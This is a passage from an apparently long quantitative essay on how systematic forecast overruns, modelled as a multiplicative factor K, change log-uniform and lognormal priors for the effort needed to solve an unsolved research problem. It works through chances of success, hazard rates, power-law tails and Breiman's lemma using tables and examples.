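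The estimator makes no mistake in any row, yet someone who reports the most likely value overruns five times in six. Applying these three versions of K to the planner's range would turn her 40% into about 31%, 40% and 44%, so she needs a K from people who meant the same thing by an estimate as her forecasters did. In the IT cost records, the estimate was usually a "most likely" figure plus a small contingency, while the developers' task estimates in *These Are Systems* behaved like medians. The label "most likely" may not be reliable either, since Jørgensen suggests in *Contrasting Ideal and Realistic Conditions* that developers may unconsciously assume ideal conditions even when asked for the most likely effort.

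Adding estimates together widens the gap. Jørgensen, in *The world is skewed*, gives the example of a shopping trip with a most likely cost of 50, a median of 60 and a mean of 65. A hundred trips will cost about 6,500, but a hundred times the most likely cost is 5,000. A researcher who adds up the most likely effort for each part of a large problem will underestimate the total in the same way, so the planner should ask how her forecasters got their totals.

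The range might also be one person's minimum and maximum. Jørgensen's *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* shows that software professionals tend to ignore the confidence level when they give such intervals, so an interval meant to hold the actual effort 90% of the time may have no clear meaning. An article on InfoQ adds that 90% intervals are systematically too narrow and recommends setting them from records of past errors. K can't correct this because it records how far single figures missed, and moving both ends of an interval upwards doesn't make it wider. Jørgensen tested the recommended approach with 19 estimation teams at one company. Teams that first set out the errors of similar past projects judged their own uncertainty much more realistically than teams that estimated as usual.

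### When larger estimates overrun by more

The remaining premise is that K has the same distribution for large and small estimates. To see what happens when it doesn't, let G be equally likely to be 100, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, and let K be equally likely to be 1, 3 or 10. If G and K are independent, there are nine equally likely outcomes. If K rises with G, so that K is 1 when G is 100, 3 when G is 1,000 and 10 when G is 10,000, there are only three. The table also includes the reverse case, where the smallest estimate has the largest overrun.

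| K and G | Chance that D is at most 1,000 | Median D | Mean D | Chance that D is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 3,000 | 17,300 | 11% |
| K rises with G | 33% | 3,000 | 34,400 | 33% |
| K falls with G | 33% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 0% |

The separate distributions of G and K are the same in every row, and so is the median of D. But when K rises with G, the most expensive outcome becomes three times as likely and the mean doubles. In general,

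Var(ln D) = Var(ln G) + Var(ln K) + 2 Cov(ln G, ln K),

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance, which is positive when large estimates come with large overruns. The convolution formula leaves out the last term.

Studies of finished projects disagree about whether larger projects overrun by a larger percentage. According to Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error*, the result depends on how researchers measure size. Studies that use the actual cost find that the percentage overrun increases with size, while studies that use the estimated cost find that it decreases or doesn't change. Jørgensen and his colleagues attribute much of this pattern to a statistical artefact.

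Two invented cases show how the artefact can arise even when size has no effect on anyone's judgement. If every project is estimated at 100 and takes either 50 or 200 at random, then all the projects that turn out large have overrun. If instead every project takes 100 and the estimators guess either 50 or 200 at random, then all the projects with large estimates have underrun.

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the observational studies aren't reliable evidence of a bias related to size. But the planner only wants to predict the outcome from the estimate, so in the second case she would be right to expect a smaller overrun from a larger estimate, whatever the cause. Some of the very high forecasts for her problem are probably high by chance, and K should be lower for those.

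Other evidence points the opposite way. Controlled experiments, which Jørgensen and colleagues consider more robust, suggest that people underestimate larger tasks more, although the experiments covered only small tasks. Oglend, Osmundsen and Lorentzen found that larger investments increased project overruns. In a second study in *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen paid 42 software companies to estimate a simple web application and a much more complex inventory system. For the complex system, 36% of companies thought they were more than 80% likely to exceed their own estimate, compared with 28% for the simple one. Complexity seems to have changed what the companies meant by an estimate, which would raise K for harder work.

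Unfamiliarity may matter more than size. The Department for Transport's standard uplifts are largest for the earliest estimates, and it allows larger ones for particularly novel schemes. For IT projects, the standard uplift is 69% at the first outline business case and 42% at the final one. The IT cost records used estimates from the final business case, so their K probably understates how far forecasts for an unsolved research problem will miss. An early estimate would raise K across the planner's whole range. Novelty might raise it mostly at the upper end, if the people with the highest forecasts think the problem needs new ideas.

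The evidence is mixed, so independence is a reasonable starting assumption, and the planner can test how much her result depends on it. If actual effort grew as the estimate to the power 1.1, rather than the roughly 0.9 found in the public software datasets, the typical K would be about three times as large at the upper end of her range as at the lower end.

### Correcting the corrected estimate

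Hofstadter's law, which These Are Systems quotes, holds that work always takes longer than people expect, even when they allow for Hofstadter's law. Taken literally, it leads to a regress. If estimates fall short by a factor of 2, an estimate of 100 becomes 200. But 200 is now the planner's estimate, so the same correction raises it to 400, and then to 800. After n rounds the logarithm of the estimate has risen by n times ln 2, and the argument gives no reason to stop. Seven rounds would raise the lower bound of her range from 10 to 1,280, above her budget, although she has learned nothing about the problem.

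Treating a corrected figure as a raw estimate counts the same error twice. The estimates behind K are the ones people gave before any such correction. If actual effort is always exactly twice the raw estimate, doubling the estimate removes the whole shortfall. If K varies around a median of 2, the doubled figure will be too low no more often than it is too high. A second correction would need a record showing that corrected estimates had also fallen short.

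The developers in These Are Systems tried to correct their average shortfall of 1.6 but did not remove it. The 1.6 compares actual time with the estimates they gave after trying, so applying it to those estimates corrects for the error only once. Their experience shows that intending to correct an estimate may not change it. So when the planner says that she has already allowed for overruns, she should be able to point to the change she made, such as an upper bound moved from 200,000 to 1,000,000.

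Some evidence suggests that one correction helps. Oxford Global Projects reviewed studies that adjusted forecasts using the record of similar projects. In one, covering 420 building projects in Turkey, the adjusted forecasts were more accurate than conventional ones. Two others, covering nine and ten British offshore wind farms, found that the adjustment made projects more likely to finish on time and within budget. The consultancy uses this method itself, and the wind farm samples are tiny. None of these results supports applying the same factor again.

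### What project records can lend to a one-off problem

All of this assumes that K from finished projects is informative about a research problem that nobody has solved. Oxford Global Projects concludes that past projects improve a forecast only if they are similar to the new one, large enough and numerous enough, and that 20 to 30 similar projects suffice in practice. An open conjecture has no such group of earlier cases. But K describes how people's estimates go wrong, and forecasters can make familiar mistakes even on a problem with no precedent.

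How much carries over depends on why the mistakes happen. The consultancy names three possible causes: optimism, deliberate misrepresentation, and economic incentives to get projects approved. Optimism can affect the planner's private guess, but the other two have little bearing on it. All three may affect forecasts from researchers who want funding. A K measured on projects that needed approval could therefore be too high for her private guess, though the early stage of the forecast and the novelty of the problem would have the opposite effect.

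In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) doubt claims that a project has no precedent. They asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with an average cost overrun 5 percentage points higher. They then searched a larger database for projects similar to the 59 rated 7 or above, and found that every one had a predecessor in the same organisation or industry. They conclude that the belief itself harms projects, because managers who think they have nothing to learn from other projects don't look at them. The association could also arise because managers of troubled projects are more willing to call them unique.

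The finding that all 59 projects had predecessors is strong evidence about IT but weak evidence about fusion or mathematics, where a first solution has no predecessor. Still, the article includes a case closer to the planner's. In 2004 the Swedish government needed to know how much to collect from the nuclear industry for dismantling its power plants, and no country had yet completed a full dismantling programme. Flyvbjerg had data only on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways and thought he couldn't help. The official in charge proposed using those data as a floor, assuming that nuclear decommissioning would be riskier. The industry could then start paying, and the government could adjust the payments as it learned more.

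The planner could likewise use K from project records as the minimum to allow for when her range consists of raw forecasts. She can't learn from those records how far above that minimum to go, or how large the extreme overruns of research problems are. For that she would need to record estimates and actual effort in her own field, starting with sub-questions as people finish them. But these new records would come mainly from the easier parts, and if one sub-question holds most of the difficulty, as Cotton-Barratt warns, she will learn its overrun last.

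## Log-uniform priors: the density changes at the bounds, the chance of success changes everywhere

Suppose the planner has found that her range consists of raw forecasts, so the overrun factor applies to it. By a well-known result, multiplying a log-uniform quantity by any independent factor leaves its density unchanged, however heavy the factor's tail. But this holds exactly only for a range without ends, and hers has two, so the result doesn't guarantee that her 40% chance of success will stay the same.

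### Why a range without ends absorbs any factor

Take the density 1/x over all positive numbers and multiply every value by a fixed number k. The probability now found at x used to sit at x/k, and the multiplication has spread it over an interval k times as wide, which divides its density by k. The new density is

(1/k) × 1/(x/k) = 1/x,

so doubling every forecast changes nothing.

When the factor K varies from problem to problem, the density of K × G is the average of the densities for each possible value of K, weighted by that value's probability. Each of these densities is 1/x, so their average is too. This holds whatever the mean of K or the weight of its tail, so it applies to C, the stand-in with an infinite mean, as well as to the lognormal A. K must be independent of the estimate, because otherwise the weights would differ from one part of the range to another.

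Other power laws almost share this property. Write the density as x^(−1−β), where β (beta) is 0 for the log-uniform case and positive for a prior that favours smaller values on the log scale. Multiplying by a fixed k gives

(1/k) × (x/k)^(−1−β) = k^β × x^(−1−β).

Averaging over K then gives the same power law multiplied by E[K^β], the average of K^β. Friar, Goldman and Pérez-Mercader prove this for any independent factor in *Ubiquity of Benford's law and emergence of the reciprocal distribution*, and show that 1/x is the only power law for which E[K^β] is always 1.

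The constant differs from 1 because multiplying by K moves probability up the log scale. If β is positive, there is more probability below any point than above it, so more arrives at the point than leaves. With β = 0.5 and B, the Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.3, the constant is 1.3/(1.3 − 0.5), or about 1.6. When β reaches K's tail exponent, E[K^β] is infinite and the result no longer applies. A log-uniform prior has the same amount of probability in every doubling, so the amount arriving at a point exactly equals the amount leaving.

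The result first drew attention in computing. In *On the distribution of numbers*, Hamming (1970) showed that computer arithmetic pushes many different distributions of mantissas towards the density 1/x. A mantissa is a number's digits without its power of ten (or of whatever base the machine uses). According to Friar and colleagues, Hamming also argued that once one quantity in a calculation has this distribution, so does the result of every later step. He called this persistence, and they suggest "contagiousness" as a better word.

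The result is exact for mantissas, even though they lie in a bounded range such as 0.1 to 1, because a computer rescales any product that falls outside the range. It stores 0.2 × 0.3 as 0.6 with the power of ten reduced by one, so products that fall below the bottom of the range re-enter from the top. The planner doesn't rescale effort this way, so a problem forecast at 800,000 researcher-years that takes 1,600,000 leaves the range from 10 to 1,000,000 and doesn't reappear near 10.

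The density 1/x is also the prior of someone who knows nothing about scale. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, illustrates the argument with two equally ignorant people who time the same random process with watches that run at different speeds. They must still hold the same prior for its rate. He credits the rule to Jeffreys, who recommended it in the 1930s because the prior keeps the same form for a quantity and for any power of it.

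The planner's forecasters have in effect measured the work in optimistic researcher-years, each worth K real ones, where K is the unknown overrun factor. If she knew nothing about the scale of the problem, learning that the unit was unreliable would not change her beliefs about it. But she does know something about scale, because she has ruled out anything below 10 or above 1,000,000, and the overrun factor makes that knowledge less reliable.

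### What happens near the two bounds

With bounds at a and b, a required effort of z can arise only if the estimate z/K lies between a and b, which means that K must lie between z/b and z/a. Every such value of K contributes the same density as before, and all other values contribute nothing. The density of D at z is therefore

1/(zw) × P(z/b ≤ K ≤ z/a),

which is the planner's original density multiplied by the probability that K lies in that interval. For the planner's budget of 1,000, the interval runs from 0.001 to 100, and nearly every overrun lies inside it. Close to a bound the interval excludes values of K that occur often.

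The table gives this probability at several points for the four stand-ins. The original density was zero above 1,000,000, so the last two rows show the new density as a share of 1/(zw), the value the original density would have had if its range had continued.

| Required effort | A: lognormal | B: Pareto, 1.3 | C: Pareto, 0.92 | D: IT-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| 20 | 50% | 59% | 47% | 89% |
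| 100 | 95% | 95% | 88% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000,000 | 50% | 41% | 53% | 11% |
| 10,000,000 | 5% | 5% | 12% | 1% |

The density falls near the lower bound, and at the upper bound it declines gradually instead of dropping abruptly. In between, it hardly changes. Cotton-Barratt uses the model to derive the chance, judged before any work starts, that one more unit of effort at z will solve the problem, and this hardly changes there either. For the planner's thousandth researcher-year, it goes from 1 in 11,500 to 1 in 11,700 under C, the most pessimistic of the four.

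This stability depends on K being independent of the estimate. If actual effort grew as the estimate to the power 1.1, with no overrun at the lower bound, the range would stretch to about 3,200,000 and the density would fall by 9% throughout. With a power of 0.9, which is about the value in the public software records, the range would end near 320,000 and the density would rise by 11%. The planner's 40% would become 36% in the first case and 44% in the second, before any further overrun.

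### Why the chance of success falls at every budget

The correction lowers a planner's chance of success even when her budget lies well inside the range, where the density has hardly changed. Her chance of success is the area under the density from the lower bound up to her budget, and that area includes the region near the lower bound where the density has fallen.

The size of the loss follows from one short calculation. Suppose the overrun factor for her problem is k. The work then succeeds within a budget z if the estimate was at most z/k, and the chance of that is ln(z/(ka))/w. Averaging over the possible values of K gives

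P(D ≤ z) ≈ ln(z/a)/w − E[ln K]/w.

The first term is the original chance of success. The second is the mean logarithm of the overrun factor, divided by the width of the range, and it doesn't depend on z. So under a log-uniform prior, the chance of success falls by about the same number of percentage points at every budget that is not close to a bound.

The lost probability moves above b. If K is never below 1, the chance of success at an interior budget falls by the amount that moves above b. With A, some projects underrun, so a small part of the probability moves below a, and the chance of success there falls by the amount above b minus the amount below a.

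For the planner the results are as follows.

| Factor applied | Mean of ln K | Success by 1,000 | Median | Probability below 10 | Probability above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 3,160 | 0% | 0% |
| A: lognormal | 0.69 | 34.0% | 6,320 | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| B: Pareto, 1.3 | 0.77 | 33.3% | 6,820 | 0% | 6.7% |
| C: Pareto, 0.92 | 1.09 | 30.7% | 9,360 | 0% | 9.4% |
| D: IT-like | 0.16 | 38.7% | 3,690 | 0% | 1.3% |

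The formula is an approximation because it gives a negative chance of success when K is very large. If K exceeds 100, even a problem estimated at 10 researcher-years takes more than the planner's 1,000. Her chance is then zero, however large K is. For C, the formula gives a loss of 9.4 points, while the exact loss is 9.3. For the other three, the difference is too small to matter.

The same fact explains why an infinite mean has so little effect on the chance of success here. C differs from B mainly in its extreme overruns, but the planner's chance of success doesn't depend on how far overruns exceed a factor of 100. Most of the difference in the chance of success between B and C comes from K between 2 and 100, where C puts more probability. A and B give chances within a percentage point of each other, despite their very different tails, because their average logarithms are nearly the same.

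The geometric mean of K, which is the exponential of the mean of ln K, gives another way to read the correction. For A to D it is 2.0, 2.2, 3.0 and 1.2. After the correction, a budget of 1,000 researcher-years gives about the same chance of success as a budget of 1,000 divided by the geometric mean gave before. That smaller budget is 500 researcher-years under A and about 340 under C. The median rises by the same multiple, so it triples under C, while the chance of success falls by only about a quarter of its value.

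These changes are modest, but whether they matter depends on the planner's original chance of success. C cuts her chance from 20% to 12% at a budget of 100, and from 80% to 71% at a budget of 100,000. The loss in points is similar, though a little smaller at 100 because that budget is close to the lower bound. But she loses two-fifths of her original chance at the smaller budget and about an eighth at the larger one.

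D is the most relevant case if the planner believes that research overruns the way IT costs do. Under D, nearly nine in ten projects come in at their estimate, and her chance of success falls by just over one percentage point. It falls further only if she believes that ordinary research problems overrun too, as A, B and C assume. For a budget in the middle of a wide range, knowing how often forecasts fall short by a factor of 2 or 3 is more useful than knowing how bad the worst case is.

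Applying A twice leaves the density at 1,000 researcher-years almost unchanged, because a log-uniform density without bounds would stay the same under any number of factors. But the chance of success falls again, to 28%. So even with a log-uniform prior, the regress in Hofstadter's law would lower the chance of success by about six points a round, and she would not see this by looking at the middle of the density curve.

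### Narrow ranges lose more

The loss is the mean of log₁₀ K divided by w, the width of the range in orders of magnitude, so the same overrun factor lowers the chance of success more when the range is narrow. The mean of log₁₀ K is 0.30 for A, 0.33 for B, 0.47 for C and 0.07 for D. The planner's range covers five orders of magnitude, so C lowers her chance of success by 0.47/5, or 9.4 percentage points. If her range covered ten, the loss would be 4.7 points.

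Now suppose a second planner is more confident. She puts the required effort between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years, again with equal probability for each factor of ten, and has the same budget of 1,000. Her chance of success before any correction is 50%.

| Factor applied | Range of 10 to 1,000,000 | Range of 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| A: lognormal | 34% | 35% |
| B: Pareto, 1.3 | 33% | 34% |
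| C: Pareto, 0.92 | 31% | 29% |
| D: IT-like | 39% | 47% |

She starts ten points ahead of the first planner but is behind after C is applied, and 23% of the probability now lies above her upper bound of 10,000. The simple formula gives a loss of 24 points, but the exact loss is 21 because her chance of success cannot fall below zero. Her budget is only ten times her lower bound, so it reaches zero whenever C exceeds 10, which happens in 12% of cases.

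Each factor of ten in her range holds 50% of the probability, so the range would fail Cotton-Barratt's 30% criterion, and the correction affects her more for the same reason. She is relying on the forecasts being roughly right, so it matters a great deal if such forecasts are usually too low. The first planner's range already gives a 60% chance that the problem is too hard for her budget, and an overrun raises that chance only slightly.

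So if the first planner consults more experts and narrows her range from five orders of magnitude to two, the overrun factor becomes more important even as she grows more confident. Narrowing the range removes the uncertainty between forecasts but not the error they share.

### The chance that more effort will succeed

So far the planner has been judging the problem before work begins. Once a field has spent z researcher-years without success, she needs the hazard, the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds. It equals the density at z divided by the probability that D is greater than z. For the original prior this is

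[1/(zw)] / [ln(b/z)/w] = 1/(z ln(b/z)),

which is Cotton-Barratt's formula.

This hazard falls as effort accumulates until z reaches b/e, about 368,000 researcher-years for the planner, and then rises without limit as z approaches b. After 990,000 researcher-years of failure, the original prior implies that the next 10,000 are certain to solve the problem. That certainty comes entirely from the assumption that D can't exceed 1,000,000, which researchers who had failed for so long would have good reason to doubt.

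The overrun factor builds that doubt into the prior. Take a Pareto factor that starts at 1 with tail exponent α, as in B and C. The mean of ln K is then 1/α, and for z well above the lower bound and no greater than b the probability that D exceeds z is

[ln(b/z) + 1/α]/w.

The density there is still about 1/(zw), so the hazard becomes

1/(z × [ln(b/z) + 1/α]).

The added term 1/α keeps the bracket above zero. At z = b, the logarithm is zero and the hazard is α/b. In the planner's case, after 990,000 researcher-years without success, the next 10,000 have about a 1.3% chance of success under B and 0.9% under C.

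Beyond b every solution involves an overrun. For a given estimate G, the chance that K × G exceeds z is (G/z)^α, and averaging over all the estimates in the range gives a constant times z^(−α). That is a Pareto tail with exponent α, so the hazard is

α/z.

Past b, doubling the effort leaves a fraction 2^(−α) of the remaining cases unsolved. Each doubling therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−α), which is 59% for B and 47% for C, no matter how many doublings have already failed.

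The table shows the chance that a field will solve the problem by doubling its total effort, given that the effort so far has failed.

| Effort so far | No correction | A: lognormal | B: Pareto, 1.3 | C: Pareto, 0.92 | D: IT-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 28% |
| 500,000 | 100% | 41% | 47% | 39% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | none possible | 52% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
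| 2,000,000 | none possible | 64% | 59% | 47% | 59% |

At the planner's budget, the correction hardly changes the outlook for further work, because the density is nearly the same and the probability that the problem is still unsolved is only slightly higher. The correction becomes important as effort approaches the upper bound, where the original prior treats a forecast as a guarantee that the problem will be solved within that bound.

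Unlike the Pareto factors, the lognormal factor has a tail that thins out faster than any power law, so each further doubling far beyond b is more likely to succeed than the one before, with the chance rising from 52% to 64%. D reaches the same 59% as B once effort passes 2,000,000, because its large overruns come from the same fitted curve. D differs from B in the probability of getting that far, with only 1.3% of problems exceeding the upper bound under D, against 6.7% under B.

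Cotton-Barratt compared the formulas 1/(z ln(b/z)) and α/z as rival models. He noted that both contain 1/z and differ in a second term that represents how hard the problem is. He preferred the log-uniform box, partly because people can judge its width more easily than the exponent of a Pareto distribution. After the correction, the planner uses the first formula below b and the second above it, with a smooth transition between them. She judges the width herself and takes the exponent from project records.

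When the essay was republished as the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked whether any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution, and Cotton-Barratt answered that he had not been defending that model. The corrected prior also avoids this objection, because its Pareto tail describes how far forecasts miss, not how difficulty varies between problems, and there are at least some data on forecast misses. The first few doublings past b need overruns by factors of 2, 4 and 8, and the IT records contain a fair number of these.

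### How long a failed effort should be expected to continue

With a Pareto tail, failure so far is evidence that a lot of work remains. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, examines this pattern for lifetimes, such as how long a book stays in print. If the median remaining lifetime is always q times the age so far, he reports, the lifetime follows a Pareto distribution with

α = ln 2 / ln(1 + q).

This gives q = 0.70 for B and 1.12 for C. A field that has spent 1,000,000 researcher-years without success would have even odds of succeeding within another 700,000 under B, or 1,120,000 under C. If it reaches 2,000,000 without success, both figures double.

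In the planner's model, D is fixed from the start, so the problem doesn't get harder as people work on it. The hazard falls because each failure rules out easier possibilities. Ord separates a change in the thing itself from a change in what an observer knows about it, using the example of a radioactive particle of an unknown kind. The particle never becomes more stable, but the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to be one of the stable kinds.

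The result also holds without a fixed threshold. Suppose every researcher-year has the same small chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Ord shows that if the unknown rate is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the time to success has a power-law tail with α = 1, and each further doubling succeeds half the time. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) gave a similar argument, with an unknown constant hazard, as one reason for using a Pareto distribution. So a planner who thinks of research as luck would get a figure between those for B and C.

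Ord extends the calculation to work that becomes more productive as it goes on. If the hazard grows as effort to the power β, with an unknown multiplier, the tail exponent is β + 1. If a field's chance of success per researcher-year rises in proportion to the effort already spent, the exponent is 2, and each doubling of effort has a three in four chance of success. The tail follows a power law only if rates close to zero are possible. If the planner is sure that the rate exceeds some minimum, however small, the tail eventually shrinks much faster.

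The threshold model still needs an upper bound on the forecasts, because a log-uniform density without one has infinite area, and multiplying by K changes neither its shape nor its area. Ord describes how the astrophysicist Richard Gott avoided this problem for lifetimes. Gott treats the present as a random moment in the life of the thing observed. A longer life contains more moments at which someone could have observed it, so he divides the density by a further factor of x. The resulting density is proportional to 1/x² above the present age, which is a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

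The planner has little reason to follow him, since she didn't arrive at a random point in the history of her problem. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects to the rule more generally, because real processes have their own time scales, which belong in the prior. A theatre production that survives its first hurdles must still cope with changing tastes and the loss of nearly all its staff over a decade or a generation. The objection partly applies to the figures of 59% and 47%, which assume that the same kind of work continues, with the same forecasting error, however far effort has passed the upper bound. A field that has spent several million researcher-years has probably changed its methods and most of its people, so the constant chance per doubling is a reasonable guide for the first few doublings and a weak one after that.

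Long failure may also mean that the problem has no solution. In the essay's discussion, another reader asked how to update the required effort and the chance of impossibility together, and Cotton-Barratt replied that the box model makes this fairly simple. If the planner starts with a 10% chance of impossibility, under the original prior that chance rises to 65% after 500,000 researcher-years without success and to 100% after 1,000,000, because no other explanation is left.

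Under B the figures are 47% and 62%. The planner can still believe that the problem has a solution and that the forecasts were too low. At 1,000,000 researcher-years, the chance that a further doubling succeeds is the 38% chance that the problem is solvable multiplied by 59%, or about 22%. Under C it is also about 22%, since the heavier tail makes each doubling less likely to succeed if the problem is solvable, but makes it more likely that the problem is solvable.

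## Lognormal priors: a wider curve, and the point where a power-law tail takes over

Under a log-uniform prior, the overrun factor creates a power-law tail just above the upper bound, where the planner had put no probability. Someone who distrusts sharp bounds might prefer a lognormal prior, which has a single hump and falls off gradually on both sides. The planner can switch and keep both her median of 3,160 researcher-years and her prior's standard deviation on the log scale. That standard deviation is w/√12 for a log-uniform range, or 3.32 in her case. Her new prior has 68% of its probability between 114 and 87,800 researcher-years, and her chance of success by 1,000 is 36% instead of 40%.

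A specialist who has worked on similar problems for years has the same median of 3,160 but a sigma of only 1, so he puts 68% of his probability between 1,160 and 8,600. Neither forecaster allows for overruns, so the factor K applies to both forecasts.

### A lognormal factor adds variances

If ln G and ln K both follow the bell curve and are independent, so does their sum. The medians multiply and the variances add:

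σ_D² = σ_G² + σ_K².

Stand-in A, with a median of 2 and a sigma of 1, doubles both medians to 6,320. The specialist's sigma rises from 1 to √2, or 1.41, while the planner's rises from 3.32 to √(11.05 + 1), or 3.47. When the prior is much wider than the factor, sigma increases by only about σ_K²/(2σ_G), which is 0.15 for the planner. Her forecast could already be off by a factor of 28 in either direction at one standard deviation, so an extra error with a typical size of e, or 2.7, adds little to her uncertainty.

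The planner's chance of success by 1,000 falls from 36% to 30%, a slightly larger drop than the six points she lost with the log-uniform prior. The chance that the problem needs more than 100 times the original median, or 316,000 researcher-years, rises from 8% to 13%. For the specialist, it rises from 2 in a million to 1 in 350. A fairly ordinary overrun factor with no power law in it makes an outcome he had treated as practically impossible about 1,400 times as likely.

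The covariance term returns if K depends on the estimate. Adamska, Bielak and colleagues (2021), in *On the distribution of the product of two continuous random variables*, write it as 2ρσ_Gσ_K, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two logarithms. With ρ = 0.3, the planner's sigma becomes 3.75 and the specialist's 1.61. With ρ = −0.3, as would happen if some high forecasts are high by chance, the planner's sigma falls to 3.17, below its starting value, and the specialist's is 1.18. For someone as uncertain as the planner, a correlation of −0.15 cancels the whole increase in spread, although the median still doubles.

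Adamska and colleagues also point out that the separate spreads cannot be recovered from the product. We could therefore find σ_D from a list of the effort that solved problems took, but not how much of it came from overruns, unless someone had also recorded the estimates.

### A Pareto factor on a lognormal prior

Stand-ins B and C are Pareto distributions that start at 1, so the chance that ln K exceeds v is e^(−αv). This means ln K is an exponential variable with mean 1/α, and ln D is the sum of a normal variable and an exponential one.

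Required effort can exceed x in two ways. The estimate may already be above x, in which case any K of 1 or more leaves it there. Or the estimate G is below x and the overrun exceeds x/G, which has probability (G/x)^α. Averaging over the prior gives

P(D > x) = Φ(−u) + (x/m)^(−α) × exp(α²σ²/2) × Φ(u − ασ),

where m is the prior median, σ is the prior's sigma, u = ln(x/m)/σ, and Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. The first term covers estimates above x, and the rest covers overruns that carry a smaller estimate past x.

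This is called the Pareto-lognormal distribution. According to Reed and Jorgensen's *The Double Pareto-Lognormal Distribution* (2000), Colombi proposed it in 1990 as a model of incomes. Reed and Jorgensen treat it as a special case of a distribution with power laws in both tails, and they report that this wider family fits incomes, city populations, oil-field volumes and particle sizes well. *Zipf's law before the monetary economy and written administration* (2026) applies the Pareto-lognormal to the volumes of ancient Japanese burial mounds.

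Reed and Jorgensen derive their distribution from a quantity that starts at a lognormal value, changes by random percentages, and has a constant chance of stopping in each period. In the simplest version, with steady growth at rate g and a stopping rate of λ, the growth multiple has a power-law tail with exponent λ/g. If the work in a project grew by 10% a year while the project had a 13% chance of ending each year, the exponent would be about 1.3, the value in B. Such a process could explain a power-law tail in overruns, though it isn't evidence that they have one. It also differs from Cotton-Barratt's model, in which the required effort is fixed before anyone starts.

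The table gives the chance that the problem needs more than 100 times the prior median, for all four stand-ins.

| Factor applied | Specialist (sigma 1) | Planner (sigma 3.32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002% | 8.3% |
| A: lognormal | 0.28% | 13.0% |
| B: Pareto, 1.3 | 0.58% | 13.0% |
| C: Pareto, 0.92 | 2.2% | 15.6% |
| D: IT-like | 0.15% | 9.3% |

C roughly doubles the planner's chance, from 8% to 16%, and multiplies the specialist's by more than 10,000. More than half of the planner's 15.6% is the 8.3% she already gave to estimates above 316,000. Almost none of the specialist's 2.2% comes from such estimates, so when his problem turns out to be that hard, it is almost always because an estimate near 3,160 was far too low.

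The specialist's answer also depends much more than the planner's on which stand-in he believes. His four corrected figures differ by a factor of 15, and hers by a factor of less than 2. For the planner, A and B agree to within a tenth of a point, even though only one has a power-law tail. The specialist therefore has to consider whether the overrun records follow a lognormal or a power law, while the planner can mostly ignore that question.

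The effect on budgets is similar. Before any correction, the specialist needs about 10 times his median, or 32,000 researcher-years, for a 99% chance of success. Under C he needs 236 times his median, or about 750,000 researcher-years, an increase by a factor of 23. The planner's figure rises by a factor of only 5, from 7 million to 38 million.

More study of the problem would do little to reduce his risk of an extreme overrun. If he could reduce his sigma from 1 to zero, so that he knew exactly what a well-informed forecast would be, the chance of needing more than 100 times that forecast would fall only from 2.2% to 1.4% under C. The remaining risk is the chance that K exceeds 100. He can reduce it only by learning how forecasts like his have failed, or by finding evidence about the required effort that does not depend on a forecast.

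He may already have such evidence, if his sigma of 1 came from the effort that similar problems ended up taking. Checking where a range came from matters more when the range is narrow, because the correction changes a narrow range much more than a wide one.

### Breiman's lemma and where the power law begins

The exponent in these tails comes entirely from K, by a general result called Breiman's lemma. In words, if one factor has a power-law tail and the other has a much lighter tail, the product has a power-law tail with the same exponent. The lighter factor affects only the constant in front. In the notation used here,

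P(K × G > x) ≈ E[G^α] × P(K > x) for large x,

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as x grows. Ho and Dombry (2017), in *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution*, state the conditions. K and G must be independent and non-negative. If the tail of K is a pure power law, E[G^α] must be finite. If it is a power law multiplied by something that varies slowly, such as a logarithm, the lemma asks for slightly more, a finite E[G^(α+ε)] for some ε above zero.

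Every lognormal prior satisfies both conditions because all its moments are finite. Any prior with an upper bound also satisfies them. Breiman stated the result in 1965 for exponents up to 1, which would cover C but not B. Cui and Wang (2024), in *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector*, credit the complete version to Cline and Samorodnitsky.

For a lognormal prior the constant is m^α × exp(α²σ²/2). With B and the specialist's sigma of 1, the exponential part is 2.3. At 100 times the median the lemma then gives 2.3 × 100^(−1.3), or 0.58%, which agrees with the exact figure. With the planner's sigma of 3.32 the exponential part is about 11,300, and the same calculation gives 28, or 2,800%, which is impossible for a probability. The lemma still holds for her, but its approximation is accurate only far beyond 316,000 researcher-years.

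The power law takes over where the two densities have the same slope on logarithmic axes. The slopes are −(1 + ln(x/m)/σ²) for the lognormal and −(1 + α) for the Pareto, so they are equal where ln(x/m) = ασ², that is, at

x = m × exp(ασ²).

Below the crossover, the prior falls more gently than the overrun factor's density, so a large required effort usually means a large estimate with a modest overrun. Above it, the prior falls more steeply, and a large required effort usually means a large overrun. Reed and Jorgensen's density formula gives the same crossover. It multiplies a pure power law by a Φ term that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at that point.

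| | Crossover, as a multiple of the prior median | Chance that D exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| B, specialist | 3.7 | 31% |
| C, specialist | 2.5 | 51% |
| B, planner | 1.7 million | 0.005% |
| C, planner | 26,000 | 0.6% |

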